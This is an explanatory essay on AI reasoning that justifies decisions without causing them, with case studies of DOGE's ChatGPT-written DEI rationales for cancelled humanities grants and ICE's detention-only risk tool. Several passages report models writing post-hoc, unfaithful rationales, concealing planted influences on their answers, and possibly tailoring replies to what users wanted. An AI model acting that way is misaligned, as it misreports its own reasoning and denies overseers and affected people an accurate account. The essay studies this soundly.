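# Displayed AI reasoning that justifies a decision without having caused it

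## What it means for displayed reasoning to cause a decision

Displayed deliberation is reasoning by one or more machines that someone presents as the basis for a decision. It may be a step-by-step transcript, a short rationale attached to a letter, or the record of a multi-agent debate, in which several copies of an AI model answer a question, read each other's answers and answer again. People who receive such reasoning tend to assume that it helped produce the decision. Sometimes it did, but in other cases the decision would have been the same whatever the machine had written, and the text only made the decision easier to accept.

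In a hypothetical case, a café owner asks a city licensing office for permission to stay open until two in the morning. The office puts her file into an AI system, which writes four paragraphs saying that the rear exit is too narrow for the number of seats and that neighbours have complained twice about noise. The text ends with the word "refuse". The office refuses the application and publishes the four paragraphs in its letter and on its website under the heading "Reasons for the decision".

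Those four paragraphs are the displayed deliberation. They were a real input to the office's decision if a different deliberation, such as one ending in "grant", could have changed it. Rereading the letter cannot show whether they were.

### What the machine writes, and when

The system in the licensing office is a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It writes by making one prediction after another, and each word it writes becomes part of the input to the next prediction. A chain of thought, or reasoning trace, is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, give the example of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 centimetres. Asked for the perimeter, a model will typically write out Pythagoras' theorem, get 13 for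 the long side, add the three lengths and answer 30. Once the model has written 13, its later predictions can use that number. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long trace by default, usually in a separate block before the answer.

The reasoning shown to a reader may differ from the trace itself. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tells developers in its documentation that the reasoning text they get back is a summary and "never the raw chain of thought".

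The order of writing matters too. If the office first obtains the answer "refuse" and only then asks the model to explain it, the explanation cannot have caused the answer, because the answer came first. Reasoning written before the answer may have caused it, but the model does a great deal of internal computation before it writes the first word of its reasoning, and that computation may already fix the outcome. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) made this point in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, and used the term post-hoc for reasoning that a model produces after its conclusion is settled. Post-hoc rationalization, in people or machines, means giving reasons for a conclusion reached earlier or on other grounds.

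### The two links

Two causal steps connect the four paragraphs to the refusal. The first is from the displayed reasoning to the machine's answer, and the second is from the machine's answer or rationale to the institution's decision. Either step can be absent when the other is present.

Suppose the café owner's file contains an inspector's note, "recommend refusal", and the model would have answered "refuse" because of that note, whatever it wrote about exits. The office adopts every answer the model gives. The model's answer therefore decided the case, but the published reasons had no effect on that answer.

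Now suppose that the model's answer did depend on its reasoning about the exit and the seats, and that without this reasoning it would have answered "grant". But the head of the office had decided on Monday that the street would get no more late licences, and staff didn't run the model until Wednesday. If the model had answered "grant", the office would still have sent the refusal, just without the four paragraphs. The text accurately explains the model's answer, but the café has to close early because of Monday's decision.

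Displayed reasoning that had no effect on the model's answer can still affect the office's decision. An officer who finds the four paragraphs persuasive may refuse because of them, even though they give a false account of how the model reached its answer. It is also possible for the reasoning to affect the model's answer, and for the answer to affect the office's decision, without the reasoning affecting that decision. For example, different reasoning might change the model's answer from "refuse" to "refuse, but invite a new application", but the office would still refuse if it considers only whether the answer is yes or no.

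### Faithful and plausible

Stated reasoning is faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the answer, and plausible to the degree that it convinces a reader, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued for keeping the two separate. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. Because that belief has legal consequences, they thought a plausible but unfaithful explanation might be the worst case.

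Jacovi and Goldberg also argued that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Nor does an explanation have to be faithful to help users make better decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights random content words in a text when its answer is right, and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would make better decisions with the highlights, because the sensible-looking ones would accompany the right answers, but they would still learn nothing about how the system worked.

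Barez and colleagues divide faithfulness into four requirements, which can be applied to the café decision. Each step should be causally relevant. If the model would still conclude "refuse" from "the exit is wide enough", the sentence about the exit has no effect on the decision. The conclusion should depend on the reasoning and not on something outside it, such as the inspector's note. The reasoning should be complete, meaning that it discloses the critical causes. It should also be sound, although they apply this requirement loosely because a model can actually reach its answer through a bad argument. Relevance and dependence matter most for the question of causation. A rationale that mentions the exit but omits the noise complaints is incomplete, but it may still report a reason that affected the decision.

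Researchers often don't make this distinction. Barez and colleagues had a language model sort 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and found that 217 of them based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that a model's written reasoning shows what it computed. Of the 35 medical papers, 14 did this.

### Deserving acceptance and winning it

A similar gap exists on the institution's side. A decision is legitimate in the normative sense if it deserves acceptance, and in the descriptive sense if people accept it as rightful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces the descriptive sense mainly to the sociologist Max Weber, for whom a regime is legitimate when the people under it believe in its authority. Scholars of organizations mostly follow Mark Suchman's 1995 definition, quoted in *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues,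 2016), of legitimacy as "a generalized perception or assumption" that an entity's actions are proper or appropriate by the norms of some social system. Legitimation is the activity that produces this perception.

The political theorist David Beetham objected to the view that acceptance alone makes power legitimate. On his account, power is legitimate when "it can be justified in terms of their beliefs", meaning the beliefs of those subject to it. Suppose the café owner and her neighbours accept a refusal, but the neighbours believe that an office should refuse licences only for reasons it has weighed. If the office never weighed the reasons it printed, the refusal fails by the neighbours' own standard, even if they never find out.

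*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) draws on the psychologist Tom Tyler's research, in which people became more willing to accept decisions, even ones that went against them, when authorities gave explanations they could follow. In a 1977 passage that Deephouse and colleagues reproduce, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan made the related point that an organization adopting socially approved forms acquires an account of itself that "protects the organization from having its conduct questioned". This is proper when the account is true. An office that refused because of the exit ought to say so and benefit from it. But readers see only the text, so the office may get the same benefit from a text that had no part in the decision.

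### Legitimation theater

As a working definition, a displayed deliberation is legitimation theater when three conditions hold together:

1. Someone presents the deliberation as a ground of the decision.
2. The decision would have been the same had the deliberation come out otherwise.
3. The display raises acceptance of the decision.

Any of these conditions can fail in the licensing office. If the letter had carried the text under the heading "Automated summary of your file, for information", the office would not have presented it as a ground for the decision. If the answer "grant" would have sent the file back to an officer for review, and such reviews sometimes end in a licence, the deliberation could have affected the outcome. If the café owner throws the letter away and the neighbours distrust anything a machine writes, the display has not made the decision more accepted, even if the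 office hoped it would.

The conditions don't require intent to deceive. The head of the office who prints the paragraph about the exit to hide Monday's decision is using a pretext, a stated reason that conceals the reason acted on. But an officer can form a view from the first page of the file, skim the machine's text afterwards, and sincerely believe that she weighed it, and the effect on the café owner is the same.

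*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies a related but distinct problem, in which a model's internal activity already shows strong confidence in a final answer while the model goes on writing reasoning that does not reveal it. This concerns only the first link, from the model's reasoning to its answer. An office using such a model might still follow its answers closely.

Influence comes in degrees, so "would have been the same" is a simplification. An office may defer to the machine in one file out of twenty. Jacovi and Goldberg wanted faithfulness graded on a scale largely for this reason, and called the strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". The second link needs grading too, and an auditor with enough files can measure it. The case is harder when an office had two sufficient reasons, the street's quota and the exit, and would have refused on either. The second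 condition then counts the exit as making no difference, even if the officer had it in mind when she signed. Some will find that too strict, and whether a justification needs any causal history at all is disputed, but the condition as worded can be checked.

### Removal, substitution and dissent

The removal test checks whether taking the reasoning away changes the answer or the decision. The substitution test checks whether replacing it with contrary reasoning changes either one. The dissent test checks what the institution did in cases where the machine disagreed with it.

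Lanham and colleagues built early versions of the removal and substitution tests for chains of thought. They cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence, and also removed it entirely, asking for the answer each time. In another test, they added a mistake to one sentence, let the model continue from there, and asked again. In the licensing office, officers could decide one batch of closed files with the machine's paragraphs and another without them, or could receive paragraphs arguing for the opposite result. The dissent test may need only the records, if the model sometimes answered "grant" when an officer leaned towards refusing and the office kept the file.

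A change under each of the three tests is evidence of a different kind of influence, and the results can differ in practice. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reports removal and substitution tests on five fairly small models and four sets of two-choice questions, using 50 correct answers for each pairing of model and question set. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, the answer changed at most a fifth of the time in 18 of the 20 pairings. Changes were more common when they replaced it with reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer. On one set, which asks whether a statement about history contains an anachronism, every model switched more than half the time. Writing out the reasoning also helped accuracy least on that set. Misleading reasoning therefore changed the models' answers even on questions where they did not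 need the reasoning.

The definition asks what would have happened had the deliberation come out differently, so reasoning is a real input only if it could have come out differently without outside editing and the outcome would have followed it. Substitution, in which a researcher rewrites the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes, tests only the second condition, because the model might never have written the new text itself. If the answer is fixed beforehand and the model's own reasoning always arrives at it, the first condition fails even if rewritten reasoning would change the answer. Cox and colleagues therefore treat removing the reasoning as the direct test of whether the answer was there first. Barez and colleagues add that edited reasoning can be so unlike a model's usual output that the answer changes for that reason alone. An officer who would yield to a strong case for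 the café, but whose software never produces one, meets only the second condition.

A strong substitution result also covers only the text that the researchers altered. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three reasoning models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, and planted in the trace a reason to leave out the obvious name. This cut the share of lists containing that name from more than 99 percent to between 7 and 44 percent, depending on the model and on how reasonable the planted reason sounded. Yet when the researchers asked why the name was missing, the models mostly gave an unrelated reason, and they admitted to crude planted reasons, such as hatred of humans, less than a tenth of the time. An office that publishes an explanation requested afterwards therefore cannot use the finding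 that traces affect answers as evidence that the explanation is accurate.

The opposite case is also possible, where removing the reasoning changes the decision but changing its content does not. Valmeekam and Palod (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained some models on problems with correct reasoning traces and others on problems with unrelated traces. The second group did about as well as the first, which had clearly beaten models trained on solutions alone. How far this applies to ordinary language models is uncertain. Lanham and colleagues found that rows of dots in place of the reasoning did not improve accuracy, and *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) reports evidence that content matters and length does not. But offices can certainly behave this way. If the rules forbid a refusal without a written rationale on file, removing the four paragraphs will prevent the refusal,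 while replacing them with any other four will still allow it.

Measures of the first link disagree often enough that a verdict shouldn't rest on just one. A common measure marks a chain of thought as unfaithful if it doesn't mention a hint that changed the answer. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) ran other tests, including a form of removal, on chains that had failed this measure, and for some models more than half passed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that trained models to do better on one measure and then checked the others, concludes that the measures capture different aspects of faithfulness and should be treated as a family.

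The dissent test checks the second link. An office that always follows the model, including when the model answers "grant" and the officer was inclined to refuse, passes even if nobody reads the reasoning. The four paragraphs might still have played no part in producing the answer, which could have come from the inspector's note. An office that overrules every dissent fails, however faithful the model's reasoning is. If the records contain no dissents, the test is inconclusive, because the officers may have followed the model each time or its answers may have happened to match what they had already decided.

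## The ChatGPT rationales for cancelling US humanities grants

In early April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 humanities grants, worth over $100 million in total. Officials had listed the grants in spreadsheets with a column headed "DEI Rationale", and ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had written many of the entries. DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion, which the new administration had told its agencies to stop funding. Scholarly associations and individual grant holders sued, and the case produced the emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony needed to examine the second link, from ChatGPT's answer to the government's decision.

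The grants came from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency. Judge Colleen McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of how they were cancelled. Summary judgment is a ruling without a trial, available when the parties have no genuine dispute about any important fact.

### From staff ratings to termination notices

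NEH normally awards grants slowly. Expert panels assess a proposal, staff make a recommendation, a council of private citizens reviews it, and the chairperson decides. The agency almost never took back an award. Adam Wolfson, a senior official who had worked there for about two decades, could recall only a couple of terminations, and in the examples he remembered, the grantee had broken the grant's terms.

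In January 2025 President Trump issued executive orders against federal funding for DEI, environmental justice and "gender ideology". NEH staff responded by reviewing the grants made since January 2021 and rating each one "high", "medium", "low" or "not applicable" by how closely it seemed to relate to those subjects. The ratings did not themselves end any grants, and Michael McDonald, then the acting chairman, testified that they were meant to identify grants for possible termination.

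Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a body created in 2025 within the Executive Office of the President, then took over. Neither had previously worked in government or administered grants. Before they first met NEH's leaders on 12 March 2025, Fox had searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal", "melting pot" and "equality", and had sorted grants from the Biden years under the headings "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". He later conceded that these labels were subjective.

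On the day of the meeting, Cavanaugh sent McDonald another spreadsheet, called "Biden Grants". It listed 1,295 grants with about $322 million still unspent, which he thought the government could "presumably" claw back. Wolfson sent the staff ratings to DOGE the next day. Before Fox and Cavanaugh received NEH's own assessment, they already had one list based on keywords and another based on who had been president.

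Fox went back through the grants that staff had marked "not applicable". He testified that he wanted to "isolate" more grants "to terminate". He pasted the short descriptions from NEH's spreadsheet into ChatGPT, each with the same question: "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a factual reply of less than 120 characters, beginning with "Yes." or "No." and then a brief explanation. Fox did not define DEI, and he admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

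The prompt required ChatGPT to begin its reply with "Yes." or "No.", so the explanation came too late to have caused the answer. If the version of ChatGPT Fox used wrote a chain of thought before replying, that text may have influenced the answer, but it was not the text he put in the spreadsheet.

Fox combined the staff ratings and ChatGPT's replies into final lists that gave each grant a "Yes" or "No" for DEI and a short rationale. He gave the lists to McDonald without saying how he had produced the rationales. McDonald testified that he did not know ChatGPT had been used and did not think AI was an appropriate tool for choosing grants to terminate.

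Most of the notices went out on 2 April. DOGE staff drafted them, typed McDonald's signature and sent them from addresses outside NEH's official channels. According to one version, the recipient's grant no longer served the agency's needs and priorities and materially failed to comply with the grant agreement, and NEH was redirecting its funds "in furtherance of the President's agenda". That version also cited an executive order on reducing the federal bureaucracy, but it mentioned neither DEI nor the rationale from the spreadsheet. Although the notice alleged noncompliance, McMahon found that the terminations did not rest on findings about individual recipients.

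### Plastics, flap books and newspapers

One of the grants supported "How the City Became Plastic", a history of how the plastics industry persuaded or pressured American cities to rewrite their building codes and waste programmes between 1950 and 1980. ChatGPT answered "Yes" and explained that the industry had influenced municipal officials to favour plastics, which affected waste management and infrastructure codes. It ended with the tag "#DEI". The reply was about 180 characters long, which exceeded the prompt's limit.

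That explanation is a reasonable summary of the project, but it gives no reason for the answer. It doesn't connect plastics with diversity, equity or inclusion, so it could just as easily have followed "No".

The rationale for a second project at least offers a connection to DEI. The University of Minnesota's Wangensteen Historical Library of Biology and Medicine wanted to digitize flap books, which have paper parts that a reader can lift, and keep them interactive. ChatGPT's explanation was that the project addressed a gap in current practice, "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts". But the project would have included a kind of book that is awkward to scan, which is not what people normally mean by inclusivity. When McDonald was shown the entry during his deposition, he agreed that it did not identify a DEI component and said that it "mischaracterizes the grant". Someone skimming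 a list of more than a thousand grants could easily see the word "inclusivity" and accept the rationale.

A third project would have digitized African-American newspapers published in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in the mid-twentieth century. ChatGPT wrote that the work "contributes to inclusivity by preserving and sharing underrepresented voices". This description is fair, and many readers would accept it as an answer to whether the project related "at all" to DEI. However, McDonald did not think the grant implicated DEI, and the description is not a lawful reason for cancelling it. Congress had instructed NEH by statute to support work reflecting the diversity of American culture, including the culture of minority communities, so the rationale is closer to an argument for keeping the grant.

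McMahon thought it likely that ChatGPT had inferred what Fox and Cavanaugh wanted and supplied rationales to satisfy them. That is possible, but she did not test it. The wording of the prompt may be enough to explain many of the results, since it covered any relation, however slight, to a term that Fox had left undefined.

### Whether the replies affected the decisions

The best evidence that the rationales had no influence on the cancellations is an email McDonald sent to Fox on 1 April. He wrote that wherever the rationale in DOGE's own spreadsheet "makes clear that there is no DEI component to the project", cancelling the funding was unjustified and Fox should let the project continue. Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox "both rejected" this recommendation.

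McDonald's words in the email seem to refer to grants for which ChatGPT had answered "No". If so, DOGE cancelled those grants despite ChatGPT's answer. In his deposition, however, McDonald explained that he had been concerned about rationales that did not give a sufficient basis for calling a grant DEI, which would include a "Yes" followed by a poor explanation. On either reading, DOGE cancelled grants even though McDonald, the acting chairman, had pointed out that the displayed reasoning did not support doing so.

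The officials' aims also suggest that the replies mattered little. McDonald said the objective was to start afresh with "a clean slate", and that open grants from the Biden administration were presumed to need review. Wolfson recalled Fox and Cavanaugh making clear that they were after DEI grants and others that "didn't fit the priorities of the new administration". An official with that aim could cancel a grant because of its date alone.

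About 1,477 grants, some 97 percent of the total, ended up on the cancellation lists. DOGE spared only about 40 from the Biden years. Most of the spared grants were for archival projects, such as the papers of George Washington, Thomas Jefferson and Albert Einstein. McDonald could not explain why DOGE had kept certain others, including a project to add 200 entries on the Revolutionary era to an encyclopedia of Virginia.

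These totals alone don't show whether DOGE followed ChatGPT's answers. They would be the same if ChatGPT had answered "No" for only 40 grants and DOGE had spared exactly those 40, following ChatGPT every time. Showing that would require knowing how many grants DOGE cancelled after a "No", and how many it kept because of one. McDonald's email suggests that DOGE cancelled some grants after a "No", but it doesn't give the number. Someone could try to work it out from the case exhibits posted by the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs, which include the compiled list of grants "to cancel" and "to keep".

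There is also evidence that the replies affected which grants were cancelled. McMahon found that DOGE selected grants for termination using the ChatGPT rationales, along with keyword searches, the DEI ratings and whether a grant dated from the Biden years. The finding matters most for the grants that staff had marked "not applicable". NEH's reviewers had found nothing in those grants that the executive orders covered, so a "Yes" from ChatGPT gave Fox a DEI classification that he did not otherwise have. He also went to some trouble to get these answers, which he would not have needed if he had firmly decided to cancel everything. The spreadsheet range that McMahon cites for the prompt covers 1,162 rows.

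But he might have wanted something to put in the column. Fox's testimony fits both explanations. He said that he used ChatGPT "to pull out anything related to DEI", which describes a search, and also "to highlight why" a grant might relate to DEI, which sounds more like collecting support for a conclusion. Fox and Cavanaugh also added more "not applicable" grants just before the mass termination, including one for Holocaust education at Seton Hall University that McDonald did not consider DEI or wasteful.

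McMahon had to decide who had made the decisions and whether their grounds were lawful, not what would have happened to any particular grant if ChatGPT had given the opposite answer. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, she ruled that the terminations discriminated against grantees both for pro-DEI viewpoints and for perceived connections to the Biden administration. ChatGPT's answer could have been decisive for a grant terminated over DEI, but it made no difference for one terminated over a connection to Biden. Both grounds were unconstitutional, so the court did not need to determine which one led to each termination.

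ChatGPT's answer is most likely to have influenced the decision on grants that staff had marked "not applicable", that Fox's keyword searches had not already caught, and for which ChatGPT answered "Yes". Some of these grants might have survived if ChatGPT had answered "No", although the clean-slate aim makes it doubtful that many would have. The size of this group is also uncertain, because McMahon describes the ChatGPT exercise as a review of the "not applicable" grants but also writes that Fox submitted each description from NEH's spreadsheet.

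ChatGPT's reply probably added little for grants that the staff or the keyword searches had already flagged, because DOGE had grounds to cancel them without it. When DOGE cancelled a grant even though the rationale showed no DEI component, the rationale clearly did not determine the outcome.

Even in the first group, probably only the word "Yes" mattered. McMahon's account does not show Fox or Cavanaugh weighing the explanations that followed it. One official, McDonald, did try to reason from them, but he had already acknowledged to Fox that "it's your decision".

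This also makes the rationales a doubtful example of legitimation theater, which requires the displayed reasoning to make people more willing to accept the decision. Grant holders did not see the rationales in their notices. McDonald saw them and objected. He eventually let DOGE use his name, but under pressure. Fox had told him there was "pressure from the top". Cavanaugh later admitted that this claim was a tactic, since the White House had applied no pressure. If anything made the cancellations look proper to grant holders, it was McDonald's signature. McMahon called McDonald's name "a fig leaf" that made it appear that the official with legal authority had made the decision.

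### How the method came to light

The plaintiffs did not have this account of the process when they first sued in May 2025, and neither did McMahon when she temporarily blocked the terminations that July. She thought the plaintiffs would probably succeed on their free speech claim, but that they had not yet shown they were likely to win on their claim that DOGE had acted without legal authority.

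A court reviewing a federal agency's action normally works from the administrative record, meaning the materials that the decision-makers considered. The government produced 27 documents as that record, all from NEH. They did not show who had chosen which grants to cancel or by what criteria, and they did not mention keyword searches or generative AI.

McMahon ruled in December 2025 that this was not the whole record and ordered the government to supplement it. She also allowed the plaintiffs to question NEH officials and DOGE staff under oath. In her later opinion, she relied on *Department of Commerce v. New York*, in which the Supreme Court rejected a contrived explanation, and on the rule that an agency cannot defend its action with reasons devised afterwards.

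The government then produced about 3,700 more documents. According to the Clearinghouse, it withheld another 96 as privileged, and in February 2026 McMahon ordered it to hand those over. The new material revealed the prompt, the replies and DOGE's role. McMahon concluded that the government had misrepresented the original record as complete and had not searched for documents in good faith.

Without this order, outsiders would have had little chance of learning how the rationales were produced. The notices did not mention them, the 27 documents did not include them, and the acting chairman whose name was on the notices could not have told anyone that the rationales came from ChatGPT. The discovery also helped the claim about DOGE's authority, which had looked weak in July but succeeded once McMahon could read the emails in which McDonald deferred to Fox.

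### The ruling and the appeal

In its defense, the government argued that if anyone had classified grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. McMahon refused to treat the two as separate actors. In a passage quoted in PBS's *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*, she called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument" and held that using it did not excuse unconstitutional conduct. Fox had chosen the question, left its key term undefined and put the answers in his lists, so it is hard to see how the software could have been responsible instead.

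She ruled for the plaintiffs on 7 May 2026 on three grounds. The terminations violated the First Amendment because the government had withdrawn money from private speakers for their viewpoints. They violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection because, according to the Clearinghouse's summary, the government had used explicit classifications such as race, sex and religion without a rational connection to a legitimate interest. They were also *ultra vires* (beyond legal power) because Congress had given DOGE no authority over NEH grants.

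None of these holdings depends on whether ChatGPT's explanations were faithful or even sensible. Even an accurate rationale, such as the one for the newspapers, could not make it lawful to cancel a grant for its viewpoint, and a better prompt would not have given DOGE the chairman's powers. The plaintiffs had also argued that the mass termination was arbitrary and capricious under the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that governs how federal agencies make decisions. That claim concerned the quality of the reasoning more directly. McMahon did not decide it, because recent Supreme Court orders had left it unclear whether her court could hear such claims about grants, and because the plaintiffs could get the same relief on the other grounds.

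She permanently barred the government from enforcing the terminations and ordered it to rescind them. NEH has begun to restore the grants, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

The government appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, on 6 July 2026, and the Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in late August. According to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, the appeals court is considering the equal protection question. ACLS had filed a separate appeal in August 2025, after McMahon dismissed the plaintiffs' claims about the wider dismantling of NEH, including programme closures and staff cuts.

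## The US immigration risk score that could recommend only detention

In June 2017 US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) reprogrammed the software that advises its officers whether to detain or release the people they arrest, so that it could no longer recommend release, and officers kept using it. By contrast, ChatGPT could answer "No" when DOGE asked whether a humanities grant related to DEI. In New York, where detainees sued, the share of people whom ICE released or offered bond fell from about 29 percent to under 2 percent.

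### How the score worked

The Risk Classification Assessment (RCA) is a rule-based program that ICE has used since 2013. Like COMPAS, a commercial risk score that some US criminal courts consult, it turns facts about a person into ratings. It adds up points for facts such as how the person entered the country, rates their flight risk and danger to the public as low, medium or high, and recommends what to do. An officer and a supervisor each record whether they agree. The RCA writes no prose, so its displayed reasoning is the points, the two ratings and the recommendation.

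The tool was originally meant to reduce detention. According to Koulish and Evans (2022), who studied data they obtained through freedom-of-information requests, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) wanted ICE to limit detention based on flight risk and danger. Federal law lets ICE hold or release many of the people it arrests while their deportation cases are pending, and ICE accepts that it must make that decision individually for each person. Detained people can ask an immigration judge for bond but may wait weeks or months for a proper hearing.

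Judge Alvin Hellerstein's *Opinion & Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2020), from the New York case *Velesaca v. Decker*, sets out the plaintiffs' account of the program's history. At first the tool could recommend release without bond, release on bond, detention without bond, or referral to a supervisor for a decision. ICE removed the bond recommendation in about 2015 and the release recommendation in mid-2017. David Hausman, a political scientist who analysed ICE's data for the plaintiffs, found the same two changes in the tool's output.

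That change left detention as the tool's only substantive recommendation, though it could still refer a case to a supervisor. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order of Dismissal and Settlement* (2022) lists the two remaining outputs as "Detain by the Department of Homeland Security" and "Supervisor to Determine-Detain or Release on Community Supervision". When Reuters reported the change in 2018, ICE said in a reply reproduced by Vice that the tool could still make recommendations about bond. The settlement contradicts this, at least for 2022, because it required ICE to remind its New York officers that the tool could not recommend bond or release alone.

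ICE presented the 2017 change as compliance with executive orders, not as a correction to the tool's predictions. DHS said it had removed "release" to fit an executive order on border security, according to ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*. The order called for an end to "catch and release", the practice of freeing people while their immigration cases were pending. In their *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Enforce the Preliminary Injunction*, the plaintiffs' lawyers, Belsher, Hodgson and colleagues (2020), quote an internal email from June 2017 that told field offices that all the tool's recommendations "will now be compliant" with that year's executive orders.

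ICE also appears to have changed the points for unlawful entry. Belsher and colleagues examined a scoring table that ICE handed over in the lawsuit. They concluded that the old rules gave 14 points to people who had entered unlawfully after 2014, none to those who had entered earlier, and 1 to those whose entry date was unknown, while the new rules gave all three groups 14. Since a total of 10 points made someone "high risk", an unlawful entry decades ago could now be enough by itself to put a person in that category.

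Jose Velesaca, one of the two named plaintiffs, had entered unlawfully on a date that ICE did not know. On the lawyers' reading, that would have added 1 point to his score before June 2017 and 14 afterwards. But an immigration judge later refused him bond because he had two convictions for drunk driving, so a genuine assessment might well have led to his detention too.

### What a fixed recommendation can tell an officer

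A recommendation to detain someone is informative only if the tool would recommend something else for some other people. Suppose that ICE arrests 100 people, of whom 30 would abscond or endanger someone. A fairly good tool might recommend detention for 27 of those 30 and for 14 of the other 70. An officer who sees "detain" would then know that the person has about a two-thirds chance (27 in 41) of being a real risk. If the tool recommends detention for all 100, the chance is still 30 percent, which the officer knew before using the tool.

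ICE's tool still gave officers some information. It rated some people low on both scales, and officers may have learned from a referral to a supervisor that a case was less clear. But low ratings could no longer lead to a recommendation of release, which is a failure at the first link. The file would still look like an individual assessment, because it would contain the points, the ratings, a recommendation and the views of two officers. Government lawyers presented the procedure that way when they defended the New York office, arguing that a supervisor made the final decision "after using a computerized risk assessment tool".

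A fixed recommendation can still influence decisions. Judith Almodovar, an ICE manager in New York, testified in 2020 that officers took the tool's recommendation into account. The tool could no longer support an officer's inclination to release someone, which may have led to some detentions. In those cases, the influence came from the officials who had reprogrammed the tool, not from the assessment of the person, which could not have changed the recommendation.

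### How release rates moved

These figures all concern ICE's New York field office. The figures up to 2019 come from Hausman's analysis, and the latest come from a 2025 ruling that Newsday reported. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) had to sue ICE to get the data behind the figures, according to NYCLU's *Jose L. Velesaca v. Decker et al*.

| People | Period | Released | Given bond |
|---|---|---|---|
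| All cases | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 16% | 13% |
| All cases | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 | under 2% | under 0.1% |
| Rated low on both risks | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 40% | 7% |
| Rated low on both risks | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 | 3% | 1% |
| Cases under the settlement | March 2022 to February 2025 | 0.8% | 0.4% |

After June 2017 the tool's recommendations could not conflict with a decision to detain, so they provide no cases for the dissent test, but its ratings are a rough substitute. ICE detained 310 of the 322 people whom the tool rated low on both scales, or 96 percent, compared with 53 percent before. The ratings may have had some influence in the earlier period, when people rated low were detained less often than people overall, but they made hardly any difference afterwards.

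Immigration judges often reached a different result, granting bond in about 40 percent of the cases in which they held a substantive hearing, according to the plaintiffs' complaint. The comparison isn't exact, because by then detainees had had more time to gather evidence and some had found lawyers. But it suggests many of these people could have won release from someone open to granting it.

The reprogramming probably did not cause the whole fall in releases. According to Quartz's *US border agents hacked their “risk assessment” system to recommend detention*, even the tool's first version recommended release in only 0.6 percent of cases nationally between July 2012 and December 2013, and officers frequently overrode those recommendations. New York officers still released many people in those years, so they can't have needed the tool to recommend release. More likely, one policy led ICE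 both to change the tool and to stop releasing people.

Reuters also reported, as NYCLU notes, that ICE booked more than 43,000 people with no criminal history into detention nationally in 2017, three times as many as in 2016. This is weaker evidence about the tool because the figure is a number of people, not the share of arrests that ended in detention, and ICE was also arresting more people without criminal records.

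ICE denied having a no-release policy. William Joyce, a deputy director of the New York office, said that officers considered each person individually, and that 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests in fiscal year 2019 involved people with convictions or pending charges. He also cited a national rise in missed court hearings. Hellerstein replied that neither the arrest figures nor the missed hearings could explain a sudden fall in releases, because ICE had not claimed that either changed sharply in 2017. He found that the plaintiffs were likely to prove that the policy existed.

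### The injunction and the worksheets

On 31 March 2020 Hellerstein issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. It barred the New York office from using any release practice stricter than those in place before 6 June 2017. ICE responded by giving its officers a worksheet for recording the reasons for each decision.

Eight months later, Almodovar testified, "We only added the worksheet." The office was still using the 2017 version of the tool and had not tried to identify which of its practices had become stricter. Nobody was assigned to review the completed worksheets. When lawyers asked her about particular worksheets, she said officers might have considered factors they had not written down.

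Incomplete worksheets can still record real reasons, but the office that produced these said it had not changed how it made decisions. ICE had responded to an order about its decisions by documenting them more, this time in records written by people.

The plaintiffs asked Hellerstein to enforce the injunction, and the two sides settled in March 2022. ICE admitted no wrongdoing. It agreed not to adopt a blanket no-release policy, to complete a worksheet in every case, and to decide each case individually, normally within 48 hours. The settlement did not require ICE to restore the release recommendation. Officers would instead be instructed that release and bond "are always available on a case-by-case basis" and that the tool "is not the final decisionmaker".

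ICE also had to send the plaintiffs' lawyers quarterly data for three years, including each person's scores, the tool's recommendation, whether the officer and supervisor agreed with it, and the final decision. The data were more useful than the worksheets for checking whether decisions ever varied, because the lawyers could compare hundreds of outcomes without judging whether any single explanation was sincere.

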